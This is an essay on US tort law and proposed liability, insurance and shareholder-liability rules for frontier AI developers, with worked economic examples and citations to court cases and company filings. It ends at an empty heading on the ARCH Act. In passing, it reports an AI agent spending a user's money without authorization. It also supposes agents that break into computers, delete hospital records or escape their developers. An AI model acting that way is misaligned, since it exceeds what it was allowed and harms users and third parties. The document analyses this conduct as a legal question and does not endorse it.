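# Special liability and financial security requirements for frontier AI developers, and the evidence needed to justify them

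## What the law already makes an AI developer pay for

Special liability and financial security requirements for frontier AI developers are proposed rules for companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The rules would hold these companies liable for harm on stricter terms than other companies, or require them to show in advance that they can pay for it. Statutes and bills usually identify frontier developers by the computing power used in training, by revenue, or by both. Supporters are mainly concerned about very large losses, such as those from a cyberattack on a power grid or an epidemic engineered with a model's help. Opponents reply that nobody has shown such losses to be likely, and that ordinary law already deals with the harm that does occur.

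In the United States, that ordinary law is mostly tort law, which lets an injured person sue a private party for money even without a contract between them. Its rules are largely made by judges and differ from state to state. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration would rather rely on this law than write new rules. It covers a good deal but has some large gaps.

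### Limited liability and bankruptcy

A company is a legal person and owes its own debts. Under limited liability, its shareholders can lose only what they invested. If investors put $100 million into a company and it then causes $1 billion of damage, the victims can claim the company's assets but not the investors' houses and savings. Courts make exceptions where owners have abused the corporate form, for instance by treating the company's bank account as their own, but rarely just because the company cannot pay. Limited liability is meant to encourage investment, since few people would buy shares in a business they do not run if each share exposed them to all its debts.

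Bankruptcy law determines who gets paid when a company can't pay everyone it owes. A filing stops most lawsuits against the company. Lenders with collateral generally come first, and injured people usually wait alongside suppliers and other unsecured creditors. Two AI companies' bankruptcies illustrate the process, though neither company is a frontier developer. Lovo, a small firm that sold AI-generated voices, filed in May 2026 with estimated assets of $245,224, and a federal judge halted a suit by voice actors who accused it of training on their voices without proper permission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). The chatbot company Character.AI, which several families had sued over the suicides or self-harm of their teenage children, filed in October. Its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational troubles,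 according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The $50 million covers creditors of every kind, so it doesn't measure the families' losses.

The law also doesn't generally require a company to set aside money for harm it might cause. In most American states, a founder can incorporate with almost no capital, and the company can pay out its profits to shareholders as long as it stays solvent. Legislatures have made exceptions for particular activities, requiring banks and insurers to keep reserves, and drivers and most employers to carry certain kinds of insurance. But a software company, including one training a frontier model, can go without liability insurance unless a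 customer or lender requires it.

### Negligence

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, described how tort law would apply to developers whose models cause large-scale harm or are used by others to cause it. The primer is now partly out of date because courts have since begun to rule. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan concluded that ordinary negligence is still the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

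A plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of injury the law compensates. The duty is broad for bodily injury and property damage. As an analysis in Lawfare explained, a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are customers. An AI developer can breach it by carelessly building, storing or releasing a model.

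How much care is enough? The best-known answer comes from Judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose in New York harbor should have kept someone aboard. Hand put the matter as algebra. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident and *L* the loss if it happens. A defendant who leaves the precaution out is negligent when

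*B* < *P* × *L*.

Where a precaution reduces the risk without eliminating it, *P* is the reduction in probability. Suppose an accident would cost $500 million and has a 1 percent chance of happening. A safeguard costing $2 million would lower the chance to 0.4 percent. That reduces the expected loss by 0.6 percent of $500 million, or $3 million, so a developer that skips the safeguard is negligent. A further safeguard costing $4 million would lower the chance from 0.4 to 0.1 percent. That would reduce the expected loss by only $1.5 million, so the developer may leave it out. If the accident happens despite the first safeguard, the developer was not negligent, and the victims bear the $500 million loss.

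Economists like this rule because, under ideal conditions, it leads a self-interested company to spend on safety until the next dollar of care would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists these conditions, which include perfect information, courts that work properly, and defendants with enough assets to pay.

Juries seldom do this calculation. They hear witnesses on what a reasonable company would have done, and they give considerable weight to common practice in the industry. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on a state report about frontier AI in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, acknowledged that a developer can cite its compliance with recognized best practices as evidence of reasonable care. But software has never had much of a recognized standard. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* recounts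 how lawyers have struggled to define careful programming, while software companies have protected themselves with terms of service that disclaim all liability. Those terms can bind users who accept them but not strangers whom the software injures, and the large accidents in dispute would mostly injure strangers.

Negligence liability also affects research into risk, because plaintiffs can demand a company's internal safety tests, and a test that found the danger beforehand is the best evidence that the company should have acted. Ramakrishnan expects this to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing dangers that outsiders are poorly placed to find. But *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), a legal commentary in the National Law Review, says that thorough, documented testing will put a defendant in a much better position. Both can be right, because a record of testing helps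 a company that acted on the results and hurts one that did not, and a company cannot know before it tests which record it will end up with.

### Whether a model is a product

Fault is less of an obstacle for a plaintiff who can sue under product liability. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks* (2025), commercial sellers are strictly liable for injuries from the foreseeable use of a defective product, whether the defect is in the design, the manufacture or the accompanying information. Courts adopted this rule partly because customers can seldom show what went wrong in the factory, and under it they don't have to.

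"Strictly" overstates the difference from negligence when the complaint is about a product's design. Courts commonly judge a design by what consumers would expect of it, or by whether a feasible alternative would have been safer at acceptable cost. The second test resembles the Hand test for negligence. It also fits language models badly, because a model's answer to a prompt does not trace back to a line of code that an engineer could have written differently.

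Product liability applies to products, not services, and courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first case in which a court considered the question for a chatbot. The mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself sued the maker of Character.AI, which argued that product liability didn't apply because software is not a tangible good. On May 21, 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claim, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reported. The ruling is narrower than that title suggests. *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) pointed out that the app counts as a product only to the extent that the alleged defect is in its design. The judge also declined to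 allow an early appeal on the question, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google settled the case along with four others.

The leading decision is a preliminary order by one trial judge. Ramakrishnan found no state court that had clearly resolved whether software is a product. OpenAI, which faces a dozen coordinated cases in San Francisco, describes ChatGPT in its filings there as a "software based service".

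Even if plaintiffs clearly won on this point, much frontier risk would remain outside product liability, because the doctrine applies only to things that a company sells or distributes commercially. Negligence law covers three kinds of harm that Ramakrishnan says product liability would miss: harm from a model the developer is using internally, from a stolen model, and from many of the models that developers publish free for anyone to run.

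Free speech is a separate obstacle to both negligence and product claims. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* says that if the First Amendment protects what a chatbot produces, most tort suits over its words would fail unless the plaintiff could meet the very demanding test for incitement. Its author believes that the amendment does protect it. The judge in *Garcia* was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that early stage of the case. The free speech argument is much weaker when the harm comes from a model breaking into a computer rather than from what it says.

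### Causation, misuse and agents that act on their own

To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that it was close enough to the risk that made the conduct careless. Both are hard to establish when a human decision comes between the conduct and the harm. Many things contribute to a suicide. A person who attacks others with a model's help has chosen to do so, and courts have traditionally been slow to make a supplier pay for a customer's crime unless the supplier had reason to foresee it. OpenAI has made this argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. The argument is weaker for a frontier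 developer that tests its models for help with biological weapons and publishes the results, because it will find it difficult to say later that such misuse was unforeseeable.

The law does not treat AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own over many steps, as employees. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but an AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a tort for which someone else might be liable. The plaintiff must instead show that the developer who trained the model or the user who set it to work was careless. Eastland found few precedents for dividing responsibility between them. A California statute bars defendants from pleading that the AI acted autonomously, but a plaintiff suing a developer must still prove that the developer was careless.

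When several companies are at fault, how much the developer pays can depend on which state's law applies. Suppose a developer trains a model and a second company adapts and sells it. A jury awards the victim $30 million and assigns 20 percent of the fault to the developer, but the seller is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $30 million from the developer. In a state that apportions liability by fault, the developer pays $6 million and the victim doesn't receive the other $24 million.

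### Which losses count

The broad duty of care covers physical injury and property damage, but the law gives much less protection against other losses. Injury to reputation has its own tort, defamation. In July 2026 a court ordered Google to defend a suit over false statements by its AI, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported. Purely financial loss is the larger gap, because negligence law imposes a duty to avoid it only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a sales agent that malfunctions because of its developer's negligence and defrauds a consumer. Under existing doctrine, neither the developer nor anyone else is liable in negligence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) cites a milder incident, in which OpenAI's agent Operator reportedly spent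 a user's money without authorization.

The gap matters for catastrophes as well as for small losses like a misspent grocery budget. Suppose an AI-run intrusion shuts down a port's computers for a week without causing physical damage. The port, the shippers and the factories waiting for parts lose a great deal of money, but they may recover nothing from the developer unless a contract or special relationship gives them a claim. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts close the gap by recognizing a duty not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. In October 2024, the American Law Institute approved a project to draft principles on civil liability for AI. The institute is a body of judges, professors and practitioners, and courts often follow its restatements of the law.

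A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages for losses such as medical bills, lost wages, and pain and suffering. For deaths, these damages tend to fall short of the figures regulators use, because courts generally leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it, as the law professor Gabriel Weil told Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Courts can add punitive damages, to punish and deter, only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, so a merely careless developer would pay none. The Constitution also limits their size, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten times the compensatory sum or more will stand. A reckless developer whose model did $2 million of damage, and came close to doing $2 billion, would therefore seldom pay more than about $20 million in punitive damages.

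### The proposals

The measures in dispute would each change one part of this arrangement.

- Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm that its model caused even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.
- Punitive damages for near misses would add to the bill for a small accident a charge for the catastrophe it could have become.
- A bond would require a developer to post money or a guarantee in advance and forfeit it if specified harm occurred.
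- Compulsory insurance would forbid a developer to operate without a policy covering harm to others.
- Shared liability would make the other frontier developers pay some of what a bankrupt rival could not.

Insurance requirements depend partly on liability rules. Weil and Arnold point out that a duty to insure accomplishes little where victims cannot sue, because the insurer then has no claims to pay and its premiums no longer reflect the risk. If a port cannot recover a week's lost business from the developer, the developer's liability insurer will not cover that loss either.

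Legislators must decide which of these measures, if any, would fix a real defect in the law at a tolerable cost, and how much evidence of danger to require before imposing it. People often argue about these two questions as if they were one. Someone may think bonds are a sound measure but want to see more harm before requiring them. Others who are already convinced of the danger may still prefer negligence law with a few repairs.

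## The argument that developers could not pay for the worst harms

Tort law makes companies careful by threatening to make them pay. The main argument for treating frontier developers differently is that after the worst accidents they could not pay. It has four steps:

1. The threat of damages gives a company a reason to be careful only up to the amount it can pay.
2. The worst harms that an AI model might cause would exceed what any developer could pay.
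3. No other motive makes up the difference.
4. Developers will therefore spend less on preventing those harms than they should.

Few economists dispute that damages beyond what a company can pay do little more to deter it. Whether AI harms would exceed that limit depends on the size of the disaster and on developers' finances, which have changed a great deal in the past year. The most serious objections are to the claim that other motives would not make developers careful enough, which supporters often leave unstated.

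### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court would award. The analysis goes back to a 1983 paper by Summers and a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gave the model in a simple form. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm if the accident happens. Society does best when the company chooses *x* to minimize

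*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*,

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, a company that can pay for everything faces exactly this sum, so it chooses the right level of care. Now suppose that its assets are *y*, which is less than *h*. If the accident happens, the company loses *y* and no more, so it minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*.

A developer that can lose no more than its assets stops spending on safety once another dollar would reduce its own expected loss by less than a dollar. If the potential harm is ten times its assets, the last dollar it spends still prevents $10 of expected harm, and the next dollar would have prevented nearly as much.

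A judgment-proof company also does too much of the risky activity. Suppose running a model earns the company $3 billion a year, benefits nobody else, and creates an expected harm of $10 billion a year. If the company's limited assets mean it expects to pay only $1 billion a year for that harm, it will run the model anyway.

The effect is worst for precautions that only make a catastrophe smaller. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives the example of a nuclear plant whose owner could build an extra concrete shell around the reactor core. The shell would matter only in an accident that had already cost more than the owner's net worth, so the owner has little financial reason to build it. An AI developer's equivalent might be a system for finding and shutting down escaped copies of its model. If the system would cut the damage from $1 trillion to $300 billion, a company worth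 $100 billion would gain nothing from it, because it would be bankrupt either way.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could take a precaution that costs $2 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Society's expected saving is 0.5 percent of $1 trillion, or $5 billion a year, so the precaution is worth taking. But the developer can lose only the $100 billion it is worth. Its expected saving is 0.5 percent of that, or $0.5 billion a year, so it skips the precaution.

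The table adds the cost of the precaution to the expected loss under strict liability, for society and for developers of different sizes.

| Who bears the cost | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $10 billion | $7 billion |
| Developer worth $100 billion | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Developer worth $400 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
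| Developer worth $1 trillion | $10 billion | $7 billion |

A developer therefore breaks even on this precaution if it has $400 billion at stake, even though that is well short of what it would need to pay for the whole disaster. The threshold rises with the cost of the precaution.

Shavell showed that limited assets weaken incentives less under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful company owes nothing under negligence. If courts would treat the precaution as reasonable care, a developer worth $300 billion faces an expected liability of $3 billion a year without the precaution and nothing with it, so it spends the $2 billion. Under strict liability, the precaution would save the developer only $1.5 billion, so it would not take it. The developer's break-even worth is $200 billion under negligence and $400 billion under strict liability. This counts against simply replacing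 negligence with strict liability, although it assumes that a court could identify the precaution afterwards and establish that the developer had left it out.

### What developers could pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) applies the judgment-proof argument to AI and cites two past disasters to illustrate the possible scale of harm. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Friedman thinks AI could help someone sabotage infrastructure or spread a virus with even worse results. The two estimates don't measure how likely an AI model is to cause such a disaster.

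Some companies have faced claims on this scale for harms that involved no new technology. Purdue Pharma, which made the addictive painkiller OxyContin, had at least $40 trillion in potential tort liabilities when it went through bankruptcy, according to *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*, an article in the Michigan Law Review. The bankruptcy court approved a plan under which some people who had suffered a potentially deadly addiction might have received $3,500. The $40 trillion counts potential claims rather than awards, so it probably overstates what Purdue would have owed after trials, but it was far more than any drug company could pay.

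Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, which made its finances much easier to examine. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the filing that the company had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. *史上最大IPO 史上最亏AI公司 为什么保险业最需要它* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, puts the valuations under discussion at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Beinsure's *Anthropic IPO filing reveals $16.3 bn revenue* (2026) gives a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, on revenue of $16.3 billion. The loss is a poor measure of the company's ability to pay, because about $72 billion of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and as the shares rose in value it had to record the notes as a larger debt.

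Anthropic's spending commitments matter more. Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Fortune's report on a later filing, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), gave about $895 billion for future spending commitments of all kinds. The company owes this money only once suppliers deliver, but if it failed, they could claim damages for the broken contracts, and those claims would generally rank equally with the victims' claims. Suppose victims of a disaster had $1 trillion in claims, and suppliers had $400 billion after reselling much of the capacity. If the company still had $131 billion in cash and no other assets it could sell, each creditor would get about 9 cents on the dollar, and the victims would share about $94 billion.

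Insurance would add little. Anthropic told investors that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company also conceded that its current policy may not provide "sufficient coverage", according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from suits by disappointed investors, so the warnings aren't estimates of risk. But *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurers did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company had given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to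 cover other parties' losses without limit.

OpenAI's known insurance cover was also small. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the amount much lower. A sale of employees' shares that month valued OpenAI at $500 billion, more than 1,600 times the $300 million figure.

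Victims can collect only what remains after a disaster, and much of a developer's market value would not remain, because it reflects investors' hopes for future profits. Anthropic might therefore be unable to compensate victims fully for a disaster costing a few hundred billion dollars. Market value is a better measure for deterrence, because shareholders lose it whether the money goes to victims or the company becomes less valuable as customers leave.

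By that measure, the worked example no longer describes Anthropic. With the company worth $1.5 trillion, its owners have more at stake than the $1 trillion loss, and the $2 billion precaution is well worth its cost to them. The argument still holds for larger disasters. If the loss would be $16 trillion, halving a 1 percent chance of it is worth $80 billion a year to society but at most $10 billion to the owners of a developer worth $2 trillion. The argument also holds for smaller developers, and for large ones that get into financial trouble. A $2 trillion company whose shares fell by 95 percent would be worth $100 billion and under pressure to cut costs.

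Courts might also order a developer to pay much less than the full cost of the harm, because they seldom award damages for purely financial loss. If a $1 trillion cyberattack led to only $200 billion in awards, a company worth $1.5 trillion might pay every judgment and still cover only a fifth of the damage.

### Other reasons to be careful

Opponents of special rules reply that a company worth more than a trillion dollars has ample reason to avoid a disaster that could destroy it. Even if nobody sued, customers and staff would leave, and governments might shut the company down. Managers have more to lose than most shareholders, because investors can spread their money over many companies, while a chief executive's career, reputation and most of their wealth usually depend on one.

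Fear of ruin can even make full liability excessive. Shavell found that if the people who might cause harm are risk-averse and cannot insure themselves, the best level of damages is below the harm. Some of the steps they would take to avoid a ruinous judgment cost more than they are worth. If they can buy full insurance at a fair price, damages should again equal the harm. Frontier developers cannot currently buy anything close to full insurance against a catastrophe, so they can fairly cite this finding.

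But fear of ruin stops growing once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, because a manager loses no more from a $16 trillion disaster than from one that only just does so. Managers may also misjudge the risk. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a commercial interest in the subject, lists several influences that reduce caution, including overconfident founders, attention to short-term profits, and the hope of a government bailout. Like limited liability, a bailout passes the worst losses on to the public.

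Anthropic's unusual structure might lead it to take precautions that the judgment-proof model predicts it would skip. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board. The filing did not reassure Mowshowitz, who thought it played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Even if the structure works, a legislature could not count on every other developer to copy it.

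### Benefits that developers do not capture

Developers also don't capture all the benefits of their models. When a model helps a doctor diagnose a patient or a small firm write its software, most of the gain may go to the patient or the firm. This is normal for new technology. William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) estimated that innovators in the United States captured only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. A developer that paid for all the harm from its models while collecting only a small part of the benefit might abandon models that society would be better off having.

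The worked example shows how serious this could be. Suppose the model produces $40 billion of benefits a year, of which the developer keeps $4 billion as profit before paying for the precaution or liability. If the developer takes the precaution, its cost and the remaining expected harm total $7 billion a year, so society gains a net $33 billion. A developer that had to bear the full $7 billion would withdraw the model, and society would gain nothing. Under today's limited liability, a developer worth $100 billion would keep running the model but skip the precaution. Society would then gain $30 billion a year, which is $3 billion less than with the precaution but far more than if the developer withdrew the model.

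How much this should worry supporters depends on which benefits are counted. A liability rule more often affects when a developer releases a model, such as now or after another three months of testing, or whether the release includes a dangerous capability along with the useful ones, than whether the public has AI at all. In those cases, the risk should be weighed only against what the public gains from the earlier or less restricted release, rather than against the enormous benefits of having AI.

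Letting developers escape liability is also a poor way to reward them for benefits they don't capture, because the hidden subsidy is larger when they are careless. In the example, the public bears $9 billion a year of expected loss if the $100 billion developer skips the precaution and $4.5 billion if it takes it. A tax credit or a government purchase could reward useful models without subsidizing carelessness. Safety research also has benefits that developers don't capture, since rivals can copy a good method, and Trout expects developers to do too little of it for that reason.

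### Racing, and harms beyond the reach of courts

Competition can lead even a very rich developer to skip a worthwhile precaution. Suppose a developer worth $2 trillion would have to delay a release to take the $2 billion precaution, and the delay would let a rival take business worth $20 billion, or 1 percent of the developer's value. The precaution would save the developer's owners at most $10 billion in expected losses, so they would rather skip it. But the rival would gain roughly what the developer lost, so most of the $20 billion is not a cost to society.

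Friedman believes that frontier developers are in this position, each skimping on precautions because it cannot trust the others to be careful. He quotes Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that he dragged his feet on AI until he realized "it's happening whether I do it or not." EconoTimes reports that Anthropic likewise warned investors that delaying or restricting a model for safety reasons could hurt its competitive position. Both companies regard caution as a disadvantage when rivals don't share it, though neither statement proves that a developer has skipped a particular precaution.

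Holding more money in reserve would not solve this problem, because the developer in the example already has plenty. A rule that delayed every developer equally would do more, since none would lose business to a rival by waiting. However, developers in other countries might not have to follow it. Friedman would instead make developers pay part of what a bankrupt rival owed, to give each a reason to watch the others.

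Some harms could leave nobody to sue and no court to hear a claim. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told investors advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After such a disaster, the developer would pay nothing, however much it owned. Its managers would presumably die with everyone else, which gives them a strong personal reason to avoid the disaster. But managers who think only of their own lives give no weight to the other eight billion people, so the gap between private and public loss is even larger than in a bankruptcy. Damages can help prevent this only if the law imposes them earlier, for instance after near misses. Otherwise a government has to rely on rules about what developers may do.

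### Making shareholders pay

Shavell listed several remedies for a judgment-proof company. The state could regulate the dangerous activity directly, but a regulator may know too little to write good rules. It could threaten managers with prison. It could require a minimum level of assets, which is simple but would shut out a poorer company even if its work did far more good than harm. It could also extend liability to a wealthier party with some control over the company, or regulate the company's insurance.

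A more radical possibility is to change limited liability itself. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, proposed that shareholders should pay the damages a company cannot, in proportion to their shares. They limited the proposal to torts because a bank can charge a risky-looking company more interest, while a stranger whom the company might hurt has no chance to bargain.

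In the earlier example, a developer worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, leaving $900 billion unpaid after the company has paid all it has. A fund with 1 percent of the shares would owe $9 billion on top of losing its investment, and a retired teacher with $10,000 of shares would owe $90,000. Neither would have to cover shareholders who failed to pay. Hansmann and Kraakman thought that such a rule would work mainly through the share price. Investors would pay less for shares in a dangerous company, which would give its managers a reason to make it safer long before any accident.

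Collecting the money would be difficult because shareholders would try to sell as soon as they heard of a disaster. Hansmann and Kraakman therefore proposed holding liable whoever owned shares when claims were filed, or earlier, when managers learned that claims were very likely. Joseph Grundfest objected in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992) that the shares would end up with investors whom American courts could not reach. The share price would then hardly reflect the risk, and the rule would deter very little.

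Grundfest's objection has less force against large investors with assets in the United States, such as the business partners that hold much of Anthropic's non-voting stock. But the company's founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share with no economic rights, and the trust chooses most of the board through stock that also has none. A rule that assigned liability by economic ownership would therefore attach no liability to those powers, and the founders would owe only in proportion to their other shares.

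American banking offers a milder precedent. From the 1860s, shareholders in a national bank that failed could lose their investment and also owe up to the par value of their shares, the amount printed on them. Someone with $1,000 of stock at par might have to pay another $1,000. Most states imposed similar rules on the banks they chartered. Congress ended this "double liability" for new national bank shares in 1933 and let existing banks end it from 1937. By then, many shareholders had received bills in the Depression, and federal deposit insurance had begun to protect depositors.

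The rule worked fairly well. Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller's *Double Liability of Bank Shareholders* (1992) found that those winding up failed national banks collected about half of what they demanded from shareholders. Evidence also suggests that the rule made banks safer. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (2021), by Felipe Aldunate, Dirk Jenter, Arthur Korteweg and colleagues, compared about 4,200 state banks in neighboring states during the Depression. Banks with ordinary limited liability got into distress 29 percent more often than banks whose shareholders faced extra liability.

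An AI version could not use par value, which modern companies usually set at a fraction of a cent per share. If it used market value, the owners of the $100 billion developer would have $200 billion at stake. That would reach the break-even point for the $2 billion precaution under negligence, but get only halfway to it under strict liability. Both results assume that the full amount is collected, which the banks' receivers did not manage. Bank failures were also common enough for shareholders to know roughly what they were risking, whereas investors in a frontier developer would have to price the risk of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

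## Liability without proof of fault

Making shareholders pay would help victims only after they had won in court, and under negligence law they win only by proving that the developer was careless. Strict liability would remove that requirement. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gave the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay anyone the tiger hurts, whatever precautions the owner took.

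### How it differs from other rules

The victim must still prove, among other things, that the tiger caused the injury and what the injury cost. The harm must also come from the danger that justified strict liability. In 1954 the Washington Supreme Court held that a mink farmer could not rely on strict liability after a company's blasting, more than two miles away, frightened the mink into killing their young. The court reasoned that the risk of frightening mink is not what makes blasting dangerous. A visitor who slipped on a wet floor in a developer's data center would likewise have to prove negligence.

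Suppose an agent deletes a hospital's patient records. What the hospital must prove depends on the rule:

- Under negligence, the hospital must prove that a reasonable developer would have done something differently.
- Under a presumption of fault, the developer must prove that it took reasonable care, and if it succeeds it pays nothing. The presumption matters most when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, because the developer then loses.
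- Under defect-based product liability, the hospital must prove that the model was less safe than the law requires. A careful developer can lose if its product was defective, but it owes nothing for harm that a sound product causes.
- Under strict liability, the hospital must prove only that the model caused the loss, and how large the loss was.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, would establish that frontier models are products. It would have courts consider whether people could override the model, whether the developer's safety protocols were reasonable, and how well the developer tested the model before release. These are largely questions about what a careful developer would have done, so design claims would still resemble negligence. The bill would help victims more through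 its evidence rules, which would require developers to keep test results and logs for six years and allow a court to hold missing records against them.

Strict liability can change a developer's behavior even where negligence law is working well. In the earlier Hand test example, a careful developer could stop adding safeguards once the chance of a $500 million accident fell to 0.4 percent, which left the victims with an expected loss of $2 million. If the model earned $1.5 million after the cost of safeguards and benefited nobody else, society would be better off without it, but only strict liability would give the developer a reason to withdraw it. Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court would never think to demand, such as research into better monitoring.

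Strict liability also makes safety testing less risky for developers, because they owe compensation whether or not they test, although ignoring a warning could still lead to punitive damages. But as Shavell showed, limited assets weaken a developer's incentives to take care more under strict liability than under negligence.

### Are frontier models abnormally dangerous?

Courts already impose strict liability for some activities without legislation. The rule goes back to an English case of 1868, in which a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, of which blasting is the standard example. To decide whether an activity qualifies, many courts weigh together six factors that the American Law Institute published in 1977 in its second Restatement of tort law. An activity need not satisfy all six.

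The first factor on the list is a high degree of risk. Blasting damages neighboring property often enough for insurers to estimate the probability, but nobody has measured how often a frontier model would cause a disaster. The lack of a measured rate wouldn't necessarily defeat a claim. The Restatement's commentary accepts a fairly small probability if the possible harm is great enough, and gives a nuclear explosion as an example. But a court would still want some evidence for the probability.

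The harm must also be likely to be great. Frontier AI fits this factor well where the danger is an attack on infrastructure or help with a biological weapon. It fits less well in the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, because many ordinary products can kill one person at a time.

A court would probably spend longest on whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk. In 1990 a federal appeals court in Chicago refused to hold a shipper strictly liable for a toxic, flammable chemical that leaked from a tank car in a nearby rail yard. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that careful maintenance and handling prevent such leaks, so negligence law could deal with them. The theft of a model from a badly secured server is a similar case. An agent that breaks into a computer despite thorough training and testing is different, because no developer knows how to rule that out. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability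 When AI Goes Rogue*, asked whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. A developer could defeat a negligence claim by showing that no reasonable precaution would have prevented the accident, but doing so would support a claim for strict liability.

Common usage counts against strict liability, which is why strict liability does not apply to driving. Only a few companies train frontier models, but a great many people use them. In a close parallel, the institute's third Restatement explains that power lines are in common usage because they run to almost every building, even though a single company may supply a town's electricity. By that reasoning, offering a popular chatbot is in common usage even if training one is not.

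The fifth factor, whether the activity is inappropriate to the place, hardly applies to AI models. Dynamite is more dangerous in a city than in a desert, but a model can do the same damage from a data center in either. The nearest equivalent might be testing a hacking agent on the open internet instead of a sealed network.

The last factor is the activity's value to the community, which a court would weigh against the danger. This factor would favor developers if the court considered the value of AI as a whole, but less so if it considered only the value of releasing one model before finishing the tests.

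The relevant volume of the third Restatement, published in 2010, reduces the test to two requirements. The activity must create a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. This version is better for plaintiffs in AI cases because it no longer considers the activity's location or social value, but the problem of the electric company remains.

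Both versions also concern activities that the defendant carries on, and courts have generally refused to extend them to the sale of a dangerous product for someone else to use. This has helped gun makers, since the shooting is the buyer's activity. A developer that sells access to a model could make the same argument, but a developer that runs an agent itself could not. The doctrine also doesn't cover purely financial loss. A plaintiff who relied on the courts alone to classify frontier AI as abnormally dangerous would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

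### The ARCH Act

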